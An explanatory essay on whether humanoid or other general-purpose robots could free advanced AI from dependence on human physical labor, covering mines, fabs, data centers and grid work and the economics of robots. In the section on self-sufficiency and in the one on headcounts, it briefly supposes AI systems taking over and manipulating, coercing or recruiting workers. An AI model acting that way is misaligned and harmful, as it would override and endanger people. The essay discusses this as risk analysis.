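# Would general-purpose humanoid robots free advanced AI from its need for human physical labor?

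## What does it mean for AI to depend on human physical labor?

Advanced AI systems are computer programs that run on equipment people build and maintain. An AI system that can design a power plant, down to the turbine drawings and the contractors' schedule, still needs people to pour the foundation and to replace a pump that seizes ten years later. The chips that run the system, the building that houses them, and the mines that supply materials for both also depend on human labor.

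The physical-labor bottleneck is the limit that AI's need for human physical labor places on what it can achieve in the physical world. A company can copy a program in minutes and order more machine tools within the year, but nobody can produce more workers on demand. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) describes this as the constraint that has always slowed physical production, and he expects AI to remove it by operating machines that do the work. Robots are the obvious candidates, and humanoid robots get most of the publicity. Whether AI needs humanoid robots specifically is a narrower question than whether it needs robots at all.

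AI depends on people for knowledge as well as physical labor. A thought experiment in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, helps separate the two. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI system tells them. The AI system supplies all the knowledge, so it depends on people only for physical labor. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

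### How many tasks, and what shape

A special-purpose machine, such as a dishwasher or a lithography machine (which prints circuit patterns onto silicon), does one task or a narrow family of tasks. A general-purpose robot can do many different tasks without being rebuilt, and it can have any shape.

Many machines fall in between. A draft robotics vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator (roughly, a jointed arm) with at least three programmable axes. By that definition, an arm that welds car doors is already multipurpose, since its owner could reprogram it to stack boxes. In practice, as Binder points out, such arms could neither see nor think, so an engineer had to script every motion beforehand at great expense. Such an arm has a fairly general body but very narrow control, so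 how general a robot is depends on its software as much as on its joints.

ISO also requires a machine to have a degree of autonomy to count as a robot, and its draft puts remotely operated manipulators in a separate class of "robotic devices". The distinction matters for the bottleneck because teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance, moves the worker away from the site but still takes up the worker's time.

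A robot's form factor is its overall shape and body plan. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, studies five form factors: humanoids, four-legged robots, robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones. A mobile manipulator combines two of these by mounting one or more arms on a moving base, usually a wheeled one.

A humanoid has roughly human proportions, with two arms and usually two legs. ISO's stricter draft definition requires a body, a head and limbs, and counts travel on the lower limbs as part of moving like a human, so it seems to exclude a human-looking torso on a wheeled base. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks uses the word for robots of human form with or without legs. He also predicts that in fifteen years there will be plenty of humanoids that look like neither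 people nor today's humanoids. If the word covers those machines too, a prediction that humanoids will take over physical work becomes very hard to get wrong, so it helps to say "wheeled humanoid" whenever the machine has wheels.

Companies that make humanoids tend to treat generality and human shape as one property. Brooks quotes the chief executive of Figure, one such company, who sees a choice between millions of robot types with one job each and a single humanoid that does millions of jobs. (Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company builds wheeled robots for warehouses.) That choice leaves out a robot, or a handful of designs, that can do many jobs without looking like a person. Denain and Rivière include such robots when they imagine "humanoid robots or mobile manipulators" becoming able to do most manual work. AI could therefore need general-purpose robots without needing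 humanoids.

### Self-sufficient AI

The most demanding test of whether AI still depends on people is whether it could keep going without them. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra defined a completely self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes chips, the industries that make and power them, and robots that can build and maintain those industries. "Indefinitely" means until growth reaches hard physical limits.

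The definition requires both upkeep and copying. Upkeep starts on the first day because power equipment and buildings wear out. Copying could begin without new hardware, because the AI systems might make their own code more efficient and fit more copies onto the chips they have. Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that, making more copies would require robots to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power stations. An AI population that could keep itself running for twenty years but never make another chip would not meet her definition.

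AI systems would not pass this test just by being able to do the work either, because enough robots would already have to exist in the right places. In Cotra's example, AI systems could operate robots well enough to build and maintain power plants, but people still do that work because nobody has handed it over. If everyone then died, the AI systems might struggle to build and deploy the robots in time to save the grid, though she allows that they might find some ingenious way out.

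Cotra regards this reliance on deployment as a merit of the definition. Once AI systems can handle every step of their own production, she expects AI companies, chip factories and equipment suppliers to race to automate, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. Lee's reporting on robots led him to the opposite view. Six years before the debate, he saw sidewalk delivery robots that worked well and looked ready to spread everywhere. They have not, and he cannot say exactly why, though he suspects a mix of repair work, reliability and thin profit margins. By Cotra's account, Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities before there were enough bodies for it to operate. Most of their disagreement is about deployment, which a definition based only on capability would leave out.

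It may also be hard to tell when AI stops depending on human physical labor. Cotra foresees an ambiguous period in which AI systems do most of the research and many robots are at work, but people still do odd tasks and nobody knows quite how replaceable they are.

Cotra chose this milestone because it bears on the danger that AI systems with goals of their own might kill everyone. A system that still relied on people to repair the grid would destroy itself by killing them. But dependence gives people only limited protection. She finds it plausible that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while people went on doing key physical jobs, and she notes that such systems could manipulate or coerce people into building whatever was missing.

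### Three thresholds

Self-sufficiency is a late milestone, as Cotra says, and much would change before anyone reached it. We can distinguish three thresholds, in rough order of difficulty: cost, growth and self-sufficiency.

An economy crosses the cost threshold when robots become cheaper than people at many jobs. The comparison must include the purchase price and the cost of repairs, energy and supervision for each hour of useful work. Lee describes a robot that works for a week and then goes back to the factory because a motor in its elbow has stopped working. That robot would be uneconomical however low its purchase price. Crossing the threshold eases the physical-labor bottleneck but need not remove it, since the "many jobs" may not include the few that all the others depend on.

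The growth threshold is the point at which an AI-run economy can expand fast even though people still do some of the work. Binder calculates that if machines do nineteen of every twenty tasks, the people who used to do all twenty can move into the remaining one, and production can grow about twentyfold before it needs more workers. He thinks AI will probably have worked out how to do the last tasks by then. The calculation assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining work and can get to it. On the second point, Lee observes that if the economy needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Beyond this threshold, there could be an industrial explosion, in which physical production accelerates rapidly because machines can build more machines without human labor.

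At the self-sufficiency threshold, the number of people needed falls to zero. A later post on Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, proposes measuring progress toward that threshold by how much a sector's output would drop if every human were removed. In farming, the drop has always been 100 percent. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90 percent if farmers lost their machines, but the machines would produce nothing without people to operate them. She calls the point at which the loss first falls below 100 percent "adequacy", meaning that machines can keep producing something without people, however badly. A sector reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow it more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. For the industries that make and run AI, adequacy is roughly bare self-sufficiency, and supremacy is well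 beyond it.

By this measure, an economy can grow fast and still be far from self-sufficient. One in which people do one indispensable task in twenty might double several times over, but its output would still fall by 100 percent if they disappeared, just as a medieval farm's would.

The thresholds need not be reached in a particular order. If there were no people, AI would have no human wages to undercut, so a small AI population might manage with expensive robots. Lee grants that if a thousand humanoid robots were enough, AI could manage even if they broke down once a week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. But he thinks a thousand would be far too few. He guesses that the society of cameras and earpieces would need tens of millions of people, and at that scale the cost and durability of each robot would matter a great deal.

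### Necessary, sufficient or fastest

One meaning of the claim that AI needs humanoids is that no other mix of machines would get an economy across the threshold. Lee holds something close to this. He expects robotics to advance mainly through specialized machines, which are cheaper and more efficient, and which do 95 to 99 percent of a job while a person carries the parts over or repairs the machine when it breaks. He thinks only humanoids could raise that share to 100 percent. Cotra replies that extensive use of general-purpose robotics would probably be enough, and that AI might even skip robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. She concedes that Lee could be right about the last few percent. His argument gives good reason to want a machine that can do whatever work the specialized machines leave over, but much less reason to think it must have a head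 and legs.

Humanoids might instead be sufficient, meaning that cheap and capable ones would end the bottleneck without any further breakthrough. That depends on how capable they are. A robot that matched the human body in every respect could, almost by definition, do the physical work on which AI depends, because human bodies already do it with the help of existing machinery. Real products may fall well short. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to believe that humanoids will do people's manual jobs just as well and more cheaply at any time within decades. Denain and Rivière stress that even if capabilities jumped overnight, human workers in factories would still have to make each robot from physical parts.

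AI could also lack the knowledge that human workers have. Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what those employees know about particular machines is hard to write down. Better robot hands would not supply that knowledge. Cotra expects companies to train AI on such work because automating it is profitable, and expects AI to become good at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

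A more modest claim is that humanoids are the fastest route, even if other routes might eventually work. RethinkX, an advocate of humanoids, makes this claim in *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026). It accepts that a wheeled cart moves boxes more efficiently than legs do and that a fixed arm welds car frames better. But it still gives humanoids the advantage for roughly the next decade, in part because people designed doorways, staircases, tools and control panels around the human body. The International Federation of Robotics is more cautious in its position paper *Humanoid Robots* (2025). It writes that the human form "could have an advantage" to the extent that surroundings suit human bodies. Binder expects surroundings to suit human bodies less over time, because a factory without human workers can mount its tools directly on robotic arms and doesn't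 need handles or triggers.

The answers may well differ from one threshold to the next. Simple robots without human form already do parts of many jobs more cheaply than people, so it is hard to argue that the cost threshold requires humanoids. Near the growth threshold, people can still fill the gaps that specialized machines leave, and the workforce Binder describes consists of factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases. The case for a machine that can do any leftover job is strongest at self-sufficiency, when people no longer fill those gaps. The argument from speed is probably stronger at the earlier thresholds, because human-shaped robots gain most while they work in buildings designed for people. An economy that has rebuilt its factories around machines has less use for the human shape.

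## Which physical jobs keep AI running today?

Any machine that frees AI from human labor will have to take over jobs that people now do in mines, factories, data centers and power networks. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of market concentration in the industries behind AI, traces a model back to the chips that run it, then to the electricity that chips and data centers use, and finally to mined minerals. Machines already do most of the routine work at some stages of that chain and very little at others.

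| Link in the chain | What people do with their hands | What machines already do | Kind of machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Operate shovels, repair trucks, prepare blasts, replace worn furnace linings | Haul rock and coal at some surface mines; hold refining processes steady | Driverless trucks; industrial control systems |
| Silicon wafers | Load furnaces, set up saws, handle and clean wafers | Grow, slice and polish the silicon | Crystal-growing furnaces, saws, polishing machines |
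| Chip fabrication | Install, service and repair the production machines | Carry wafers and print circuits on them | Hoists on ceiling tracks; lithography and other process machines |
| Data-center construction | Pull and connect cable, join pipes, test systems | Dig and lift, usually with a person at the controls | Excavators, cranes |
| Data-center operation | Swap failed parts, reconnect cables, service cooling and backup power | Detect failures, move computing work elsewhere, adjust cooling | Software and building controls |
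| Electricity generation and grid repair | Overhaul turbines, replace transformers and poles, join wires | Balance supply and demand, cut off faulty lines | Control systems, automatic switches |

### From the mine to the wafer

Driverless trucks are the most visible automation at the start of the chain. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026. The total was 3,832 a year earlier, according to GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025). Both totals include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which a person may still be driving. China's count rose from 2,090 to 3,843, while the rest of the world added only about a hundred trucks.

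Mining Technology reports that ten mines hold 30 percent of the driverless, driverless-ready or remotely operated trucks, loaders and drills at almost 300 mines. The largest fleet, 420 trucks, runs at the Baishihu coal mine in China. Coal matters to AI mainly as fuel for power stations, so the truck count is a poor guide to automation in copper or quartz mines.

Converting a mine also takes a lot of human work. Freeport, a copper producer, began switching its Bagdad mine in Arizona to autonomous trucks in 2023. By August 2025 all 33 autonomous trucks were running, while seven trucks with drivers stayed in a separate area, according to Pitts in the mining publication Skillings. Mines have to redesign their roads, intersections, maintenance access and blasting procedures around how the trucks behave, according to another Skillings article. It also reports that 217 Freeport drivers had found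 other roles by mid-September 2025, including operating shovels and supporting the autonomous system. Driverless haulage needs fewer drivers but more technicians, dispatchers and electrical engineers.

Refineries and smelters mostly run as continuous processes. Control systems hold temperatures and flows steady, while people take samples, clear blockages and replace worn parts.

Silicon for chips starts as quartz. Producers purify it, grow it into a large crystal (an ingot) and saw the ingot into thin discs (wafers). Machines do the shaping, but people have traditionally fed and adjusted them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* describes workers who load furnaces, locate the crystal's axis with X-ray equipment, saw ingots, and clean and polish wafers. Because this description is old and a worker may do only some of these tasks, it is weak evidence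 of how much loading people still do.

### Inside a chip factory

A chip factory, or fab, is probably the most automated part of the chain. Wafers travel in sealed carriers that hold up to 25 each, and small vehicles on ceiling tracks carry them between machines. Intel's D1 factory in Oregon has more than 27 miles of this track and 1,700 vehicles, and all of Intel's fabs use similar systems. Its newer Fab 52 in Arizona has over 30 miles of track, according to MobileSyrup. ServeTheHome's *Intel Fab 52 in Chandler Arizona is Running 18A* (2025), a visitor's account, describes the vehicles lowering the carriers on four wires.

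Fabs automated wafer transport early because the loads got heavier. In the early 2000s, the industry moved from wafers 200 millimeters across to 300-millimeter wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. The newer fabs adopted automated transport to handle the heavy carriers smoothly at scale, according to ManufacturingTomorrow.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced AI chips, has automated much of the handling before wafers reach the production line. TSMC's *An Admired Employer* describes a warehouse system that the company introduced at one fab in 2020. A robot lifts wafer boxes out of their packaging and a guided vehicle transports them, so warehouse staff handle 95 percent less weight by hand.

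Unpacking was harder because suppliers packed their wafers in different ways. According to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*, the company reduced the job to 16 automated steps and standardized the packing methods of 21 suppliers, after which the machines unpacked successfully 99 percent of the time. Standardizing the packing let TSMC automate the job without a robot that could open any box.

Even so, fabs employ many people. ServeTheHome's visitor saw "tons of folks" at Fab 52, many of them maintaining the machines that make the chips. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 83,825 employees at the end of 2024, including 24,404 technicians and 40,477 professionals. TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year* reports that the company had more than 90,000 employees by August 2026. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, worries that Taiwan's low birth rate will cause a shortage of engineers and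 technicians, Focus Taiwan reported in June 2026.

In the US, by contrast, the workforce in semiconductors and electronic components fell from about 401,000 in 2023 to 368,400, according to *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026), a compilation of official data by the staffing firm Amtec. Amtec also finds growing demand for new workers, so the fall should not be read as a sign of automation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 11 percent more semiconductor technicians in 2034 than in 2024.

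Installation work also continues after a fab opens. Intel expected to put about 1,200 machines on the clean-room floor of one Arizona fab. Intel shows a welder working on the level below, where electrical and plumbing connections run up to those machines through openings in the ceiling. Once the fab is open, the company considers every day which machines to replace or upgrade, according to Windows Central's *Inside Intel’s Fab 52*.

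The automated system that carries wafers through a fab needs the same kind of labor, because people still install its rails. *Installing an Automated Material Handling System in a Live Fab Environment* (2026), an account by the contractor AM Technical Solutions, describes a team adding overhead track to a working fab. The team had to place every meter of rail precisely without interrupting production.

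### Data centers and the grid

Building a data center takes electricians, pipefitters and other skilled tradespeople. Electricians pull heavy cable into place, connect it and test each circuit, while other crews install the cooling. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, examines whether the United States can find enough of these workers through 2030. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can’t be vibe-coded away*, reports that the AI build-out already has too few electricians, power-line workers and other tradespeople.

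The shortage of workers for these jobs already limits how fast AI companies can expand. It also suggests that no affordable machine can yet do the work, since companies in such a hurry would presumably buy it. Saville (2026) sees a similar shortage among operators of the computer-controlled machine tools that cut parts for data-center equipment.

Once a data center is running, software handles most routine events. It detects a failed server and moves the computing work to another one, while building controls adjust the cooling. A technician then replaces the failed part and reconnects the cables. Other workers maintain pumps, batteries and backup generators. An operator can postpone some of this work by leaving failed servers in place. A data center could therefore probably run for a while without technicians, but it would slowly lose capacity.

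The work on power networks is divided in much the same way. Control systems match generation to demand, and automatic switches cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second. The switches can often restore power without a crew if a branch has only brushed the wire, but if a storm has snapped the pole, a crew has to drive out, clear the debris, set a new pole and join the wires. Drones can help find the damage, and some utilities use robotic arms for particular jobs on live wires, but these machines generally assist a crew on site. At power stations, people open turbines to inspect and replace parts, and this work varies with the design and age of the plant.

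### What the remaining jobs demand of a body

Across the chain, machines have mostly taken over routine handling, while people still do most of the installation, fault-finding and repair. A carrier follows the same route thousands of times, so a track is worth building for it, just as a mine's roads are worth redesigning for driverless trucks. But faults differ from one another, and the broken part may be deep inside a machine or at the top of a pole. Sometimes the automation itself breaks. Lee expects that companies have already automated most routine tasks in fabs and keep people on the night shift partly because a machine may need fixing.

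Not all the remaining jobs need a human body. A shovel operator at a mine sits in a cab and moves controls, so automating that job requires controlling the shovel but doesn't require putting anything in the seat. Replacing a server part takes good hands and enough reach to get at the rack, but the floor is flat and the racks stand in rows. Servicing a fab machine can be more awkward, because the technician may have to work by touch in a narrow gap among pipes and cables.

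Mobility matters more outdoors and on building sites. Lee's examples include logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable, and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. Line workers often go up in a truck-mounted bucket instead of climbing, but someone still has to do the work at the top. The human body is poorly suited to crawl spaces, and a smaller machine might do better there if it could handle the cable. Construction is probably the hardest case because workers need reach, dexterity and mobility at once, in a building that changes from day to day.

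Almost all of these jobs require hands, but far fewer require legs. Even the need for hands depends partly on how equipment is designed. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, though people might have to rebuild the world's machines with bigger knobs. TSMC did something similar on a small scale when it standardized its suppliers' packaging. But it is easier to redesign equipment that a company is about to buy than to redesign millions of poles, pipes and transformers already in place.

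### What workers know

Much of what skilled workers know is tacit, meaning they haven't written it down and might struggle to explain it. Lee's thought experiment about the vanished semiconductor workforce depends on this kind of knowledge. He is thinking of thousands of people in Taiwan who handle very specific things, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

The billions of survivors in that scenario all have human bodies, yet Lee still thinks the restart could take decades. A robot with perfect hands would start out in the same position, able to turn any valve in the building but not knowing which one to turn. In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng goes further than Lee, calling this knowledge irreplaceable and counting it among several reasons why even a superintelligent AI could not design its way around its dependence on fabs.

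TSMC's practices give Lee some support. The company lists the loss of skilled technical staff among its business risks and says it relies on certification and on-the-job training. In 2025 it sent experts to suppliers' factories to give managers and frontline workers hands-on training in statistical process control, which uses measurements to detect when a process is drifting off course. This suggests that a manual is not enough. Still, people can pass this knowledge on. American semiconductor technicians typically start with a high school diploma and learn on the job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. However, they learn from colleagues, who would be absent in Lee's scenario.

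Cotra's first reply is that companies would already have used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach AI this work. That assumes automating it would be profitable. Lee isn't sure how much companies would gain. A fab would save some salaries, but he doubts it would run dramatically faster without people. Cotra thinks the larger gain would come from building more fabs, since AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but he suspects the main obstacle to building them in America may be the difficulty of transferring Taiwanese expertise. If he is right, companies have a strong reason to capture that knowledge but will find it hard to do so.

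Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, said that companies may have less incentive to train AI on each specialized process used to make the many components further upstream. Cotra's answer was again general-purpose robotics.

Her second reply is that AI could learn unfamiliar work by trial and error, without anyone having taught it beforehand. The later Planned Obsolescence post goes further. It suggests that once AI systems do AI research better without people, the systems they produce would probably learn new skills, such as chipmaking and mining, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would then mostly be putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

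Learning by trial and error is difficult in a fab. Intel says a wafer takes weeks to pass through the factory, so a bad setting early on might not show up as a faulty chip until much later. Inspection along the way shortens the wait, and TSMC has automated some of its defect detection. Lee's "decades" is also a guess about people who start with textbooks and machines. An AI system that had watched the machines and repair crews for years would start with much more information, so the delay would depend heavily on what companies had recorded before the experts left.

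### How many people AI depends on

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, but says she doesn't know the number. Lee says at one point that it could be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

Cotra therefore wants a detailed map of AI production that would show how many people, machines and power plants a given AI population needs, and how many people could die without affecting it. She would track the number of people needed over time, since she thinks the risk of an AI takeover depends a great deal on whether AI needs a million people or a thousand. A few thousand workers might be few enough for AI systems to coerce or recruit.

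The supply-chain maps available so far measure things other than physical labor. *Artificial Intelligence* measures market concentration, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sorts business relationships into layers, including a "talent" layer for people with AI skills. An online atlas by Globaia traces materials, for example from quartz in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, to silicon ingots and wafers. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) examines human labor, but the research it reviews on AI's "human value chains" concentrates on people who prepare data and check AI outputs. They mostly work at keyboards, so this research offers little evidence about AI's need for physical labor.

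Existing headcounts cover only small parts of the supply chain. TSMC and the whole US semiconductor and component industry together employ fewer than half a million people. A count in the tens of millions would also have to include miners, builders, power workers and the people who make their equipment, and the total would depend on where the chain ends. Collier doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy.

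A crew that repairs the power line to a data center may also serve the town next door. AI's share of the crew's hours would be small, but the data center would still lose power if the whole crew disappeared. An answer to Cotra's question about how many people could die without affecting AI would therefore have to treat everyone needed for the repair as essential. At least until robots took over the repairs, that would include the farmers who feed the crew.

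## When does one general-purpose robot beat many specialized machines?

Few of the repair and installation jobs that people still do come up often enough in the same form to justify buying a specialized machine. A bottling plant can justify a machine that puts the same cap on a million bottles, but not one that replaces a particular seal on a particular pump every six years. The long-tail argument for general-purpose robots is that physical work includes a great many such tasks, so a robot that could do thousands of them might recover its cost where no specialized machine would.

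Companies may already have reached the edge of this tail. Understanding AI (2026), Lee's newsletter, reports that robot companies can now train a robot for a specific task with enough effort, but that conventional machines already do most of the tasks worth the effort. The companies therefore look for work that varies too much for conventional machines but not too much for current AI. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, for example, a Galbot robot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. Galbot had to train the robot on every new item, though the company said this took only five minutes.

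It is harder to say how much valuable work the tail contains. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) describe the view that manufacturers have already split their work between specialized machines and tasks that need human thinking, so better robot hands would help automate few of the remaining jobs. They reply that general-purpose robots could automate small operations that can't justify a custom assembly line. Both could be true, since these robots may offer little to a car plant but a lot to a workshop that makes forty different brackets.

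### Narrow programs and broad training

Cotra expects physical automation to follow the path of software. In her debate with Lee, she says programmers automated the easier mental tasks one at a time, writing down the algorithm for arithmetic and then building separate programs for chess and certain kinds of search. In her account, harder tasks such as coding, conversation, essay writing and history questions became automatable at around the same time, once developers trained models on a very broad range of examples.

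She compares the spinning machines and factory robots of earlier centuries to the chess programs. Self-driving cars fall in between, because they handle many situations but can only drive. She expects general-purpose robots to take over the harder physical work, as broadly trained models took over the harder mental tasks.

Some evidence supports the software half of this parallel. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison between a broadly pretrained model, adjusted for particular tasks, and models trained on one task each. Over 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the pretrained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly every task. This is good evidence that broad training produces better control software, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose body outperforms a specialized machine at a task such as capping bottles.

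The parallel has two weak points. Language models could be trained on the internet, but a robot can't learn its task that way, as Virtasant (2026), a technology services firm, points out. The second is cost. A language model can take on another kind of question without new equipment, but a robot that spends the morning replacing seals can't do anything else during that time. Whether it should do that job at all depends on what a dedicated machine would cost.

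### The break-even point

Suppose a special-purpose machine costs F to design and install, plus c_s per hour of work. Suppose for now that a general-purpose robot costs nothing to set up and c_h per hour of work. Both hourly figures include energy and repairs, and c_h also includes a share of the robot's purchase price. An "hour of work" means what a person would get done in an hour, so a slow robot has a higher c_h than a fast one with the same running costs per clock hour.

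For a task that needs H hours of work in total, the special machine costs F + c_s × H and the general robot costs c_h × H. If c_h is higher than c_s, every hour on the special machine saves c_h − c_s, and those savings have to add up to more than F. The special machine is therefore cheaper when

H > F / (c_h − c_s).

If F = $200,000, c_h = $6 and c_s = $2, for example, the special machine saves $4 an hour and needs 50,000 hours of work to recover its $200,000. That is 25 worker-years at 2,000 hours a year. The general robot is cheaper for jobs smaller than that, and the special machine is cheaper for larger ones.

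The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as these variations on the example show.

| Assumption | Break-even in hours of work | In worker-years |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50,000 | 25 |
| General robot needs $50,000 of setup for the task | 37,500 | 18.75 |
| General robot takes three times as long as a person, at $6 per running hour | 12,500 | 6.25 |
| No general robot exists, and the alternative is a person at $30 an hour | 7,143 | 3.6 |

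The last row uses the hourly labor cost from one of Binder's examples. It implies that cheap general robots would compete with specialized machines as well as with people. With labor at $30 an hour, a company would build a machine for any job above about four worker-years. With robots available at $6 an hour, it would build one only for jobs above 25 worker-years. Companies would mostly keep the machines they already have, because they have spent F and a robot would have to cost less than $2 an hour to replace them.

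Slowness matters a great deal. Rivière and Denain find that autonomous robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, although a robot can make up some of the difference by working 20 hours a day. The longer day spreads the purchase price over more work, but each extra hour still adds energy use and wear.

The setup row suggests that a general-purpose robot has to be easy to set up for new tasks, as well as physically able to do them. If each new task took as much engineering as a dedicated machine, the robot would never be the cheaper choice here. Rivière and Denain make a similar point about recent demonstrations of robots turning keys or putting earphones in their case. Unless the skill transfers to new objects and places, they expect purpose-built automation to outperform a robot trained on the single task. Setup may be getting cheaper. In August 2026, according to Understanding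 AI, the company Generalist announced that its latest model could complete a new task after one human demonstration. Skild AI soon claimed the same from a single video, for tasks of up to ten minutes. These are the companies' own claims, and completing a task once after a demonstration doesn't show that a robot can do it reliably all year.

Specialized machines are clearly ahead at high volumes. *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the best humanoid demonstrations in parcel sorting reach about 1,000 picks an hour, against 1,300 to nearly 3,000 for specialized robots. Edwards is chief technology officer of a company that sells warehouse automation, so he has an interest in the comparison, but he also identifies a problem for general-purpose robots. An expensive humanoid has to work around the clock to recover its price, and a company with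 that much work could spend the same money on a specialized system that does more. A humanoid avoids this problem if its day is filled with many different jobs, each too small to justify its own machine. Those jobs would have to be close together, or the robot would spend much of its day traveling.

### What it costs to put a robot to work

F is often much larger than the price of a machine. Integration is the work of fitting a robot into a production process: choosing its gripper, building fixtures to hold the parts, programming it, connecting it to other equipment and making it safe.

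Julie Shah, a roboticist at MIT, estimates that integration costs four to five times as much as the robot itself, according to Brown's *How smaller firms can harness the potential of collaborative robots*, which would make the robot about a fifth or a sixth of the total. Her estimate appears to be several years old. The trade publication The Robot Report cites a lower rule of thumb from the Boston Consulting Group, in which the whole project costs at least three times the robot's price, so a $65,000 arm becomes a $195,000 project. The multiple rises to four or five if the job also needs conveyors or other machinery.

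More recent sources also attribute most of the cost to things other than the robot. Understanding AI says the purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of deployment. LANPDT's *Industrial Robot Integration*, a company's guide for buyers, puts the arm and its controller at 25 to 35 percent of the cost of a robot cell, which includes the arm and its tools, fixtures and guarding. All of these estimates are rules of thumb from people in or near the industry, not surveys of actual invoices.

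This helps explain why factories haven't bought more arms. Once an integrator has built a gripper, a parts feeder and a program around one job, even a reprogrammable arm is economically a special-purpose machine. Shah says that even a small change to the line can then be slow and expensive, and that many companies have to hire outside experts to make it. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of research on AI control for factory robots, also lists a lack of common integration standards among the obstacles. A robot that could look at a bin of loose parts and work out how to pick them up would save its owner the cost of the feeder and much of the programming. Those savings are probably the best economic argument for general-purpose robots.

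Humanoid robots would still need some integration. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, still keeps its deployed robots in safety enclosures away from human workers. It plans to let the robots work near people by having them slow or stop when someone comes close.

### If AI does the engineering

So far F has been the cost of human engineering, but designing machines is cognitive work, which advanced AI could do. Suppose AI engineering cuts F in the example from $200,000 to $20,000. The break-even point then falls from 25 worker-years to 2.5, or 5,000 hours. A special machine becomes cheaper than the general robot for every task between those two points, which leaves fewer tasks in the long tail for the general robot.

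In *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that the crucial step is to automate the design and construction of the machines that make products. He imagines a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A thousand general-purpose robots could each carry out all the motions, or the product could pass along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each perform one. If the robots and devices worked at the same speed, both arrangements would finish products at the same rate. But if each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as many products for the same money.

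The obstacle has been designing all those devices and making their parts. Drexler thinks AI models will take over the design. Computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers can then produce one-off parts with little labor, if the AI sticks to shapes they can make. His argument applies to motions that a factory repeats millions of times, so by itself it doesn't cover much of the tail. But cheap design could also serve smaller jobs, which is what a lower F represents.

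Prometheus, a startup co-led by Jeff Bezos, wants to build an "artificial general engineer" and make the cycle of designing and building ten times faster, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026). That goal is about speed, not cost. Drexler cites a Chinese company whose chess-playing robot would have sold for around $40,000 because its arm was so expensive to make. The company says that using AI for some of the engineering brought the cost down to $1,000. If the claim is right, the saving is more than tenfold, but it is for one mass-produced toy, not a machine that has to fit into a working factory.

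The price of parts is the most obvious limit on how far F can fall. In LANPDT's price ranges, the cheapest arm, gripper, fixtures and safety equipment cost $60,000 in total. If AI did all the remaining work for free but the parts still cost that much, the break-even point would be 15,000 hours, or 7.5 worker-years. Some of the $60,000 pays for design that AI could also do, and many jobs need only a slide and a clamp instead of an arm. Still, a tenfold cut in F seems to require cheaper hardware as well as cheaper engineering.

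Cheaper hardware also helps general robots. If AI halves the cost of everything, F and the gap between c_h and c_s both fall by half, so the break-even point stays at 25 worker-years. If instead F falls to $20,000 and the general robot's cost drops from $6 to $3 an hour, the special machine saves only $1 an hour and takes 20,000 hours, or ten worker-years, to break even. AI engineering shortens the tail only to the extent that it lowers the cost of special machines faster than that of general robots.

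Installing a machine means bolting it down, running power to it and aligning it with its neighbors, and the tradespeople who can do this are already scarce. AI can reduce this work by designing equipment that is easy to install. Drexler suggests solar panels designed for machines to place and wind turbines designed for smart cranes to assemble. Standardization can also help, as it did with TSMC's wafer packaging. In the formula, standardizing raises H by pooling many small jobs into a large one. Installing machines in existing plants is harder because each one has to fit what is already there.

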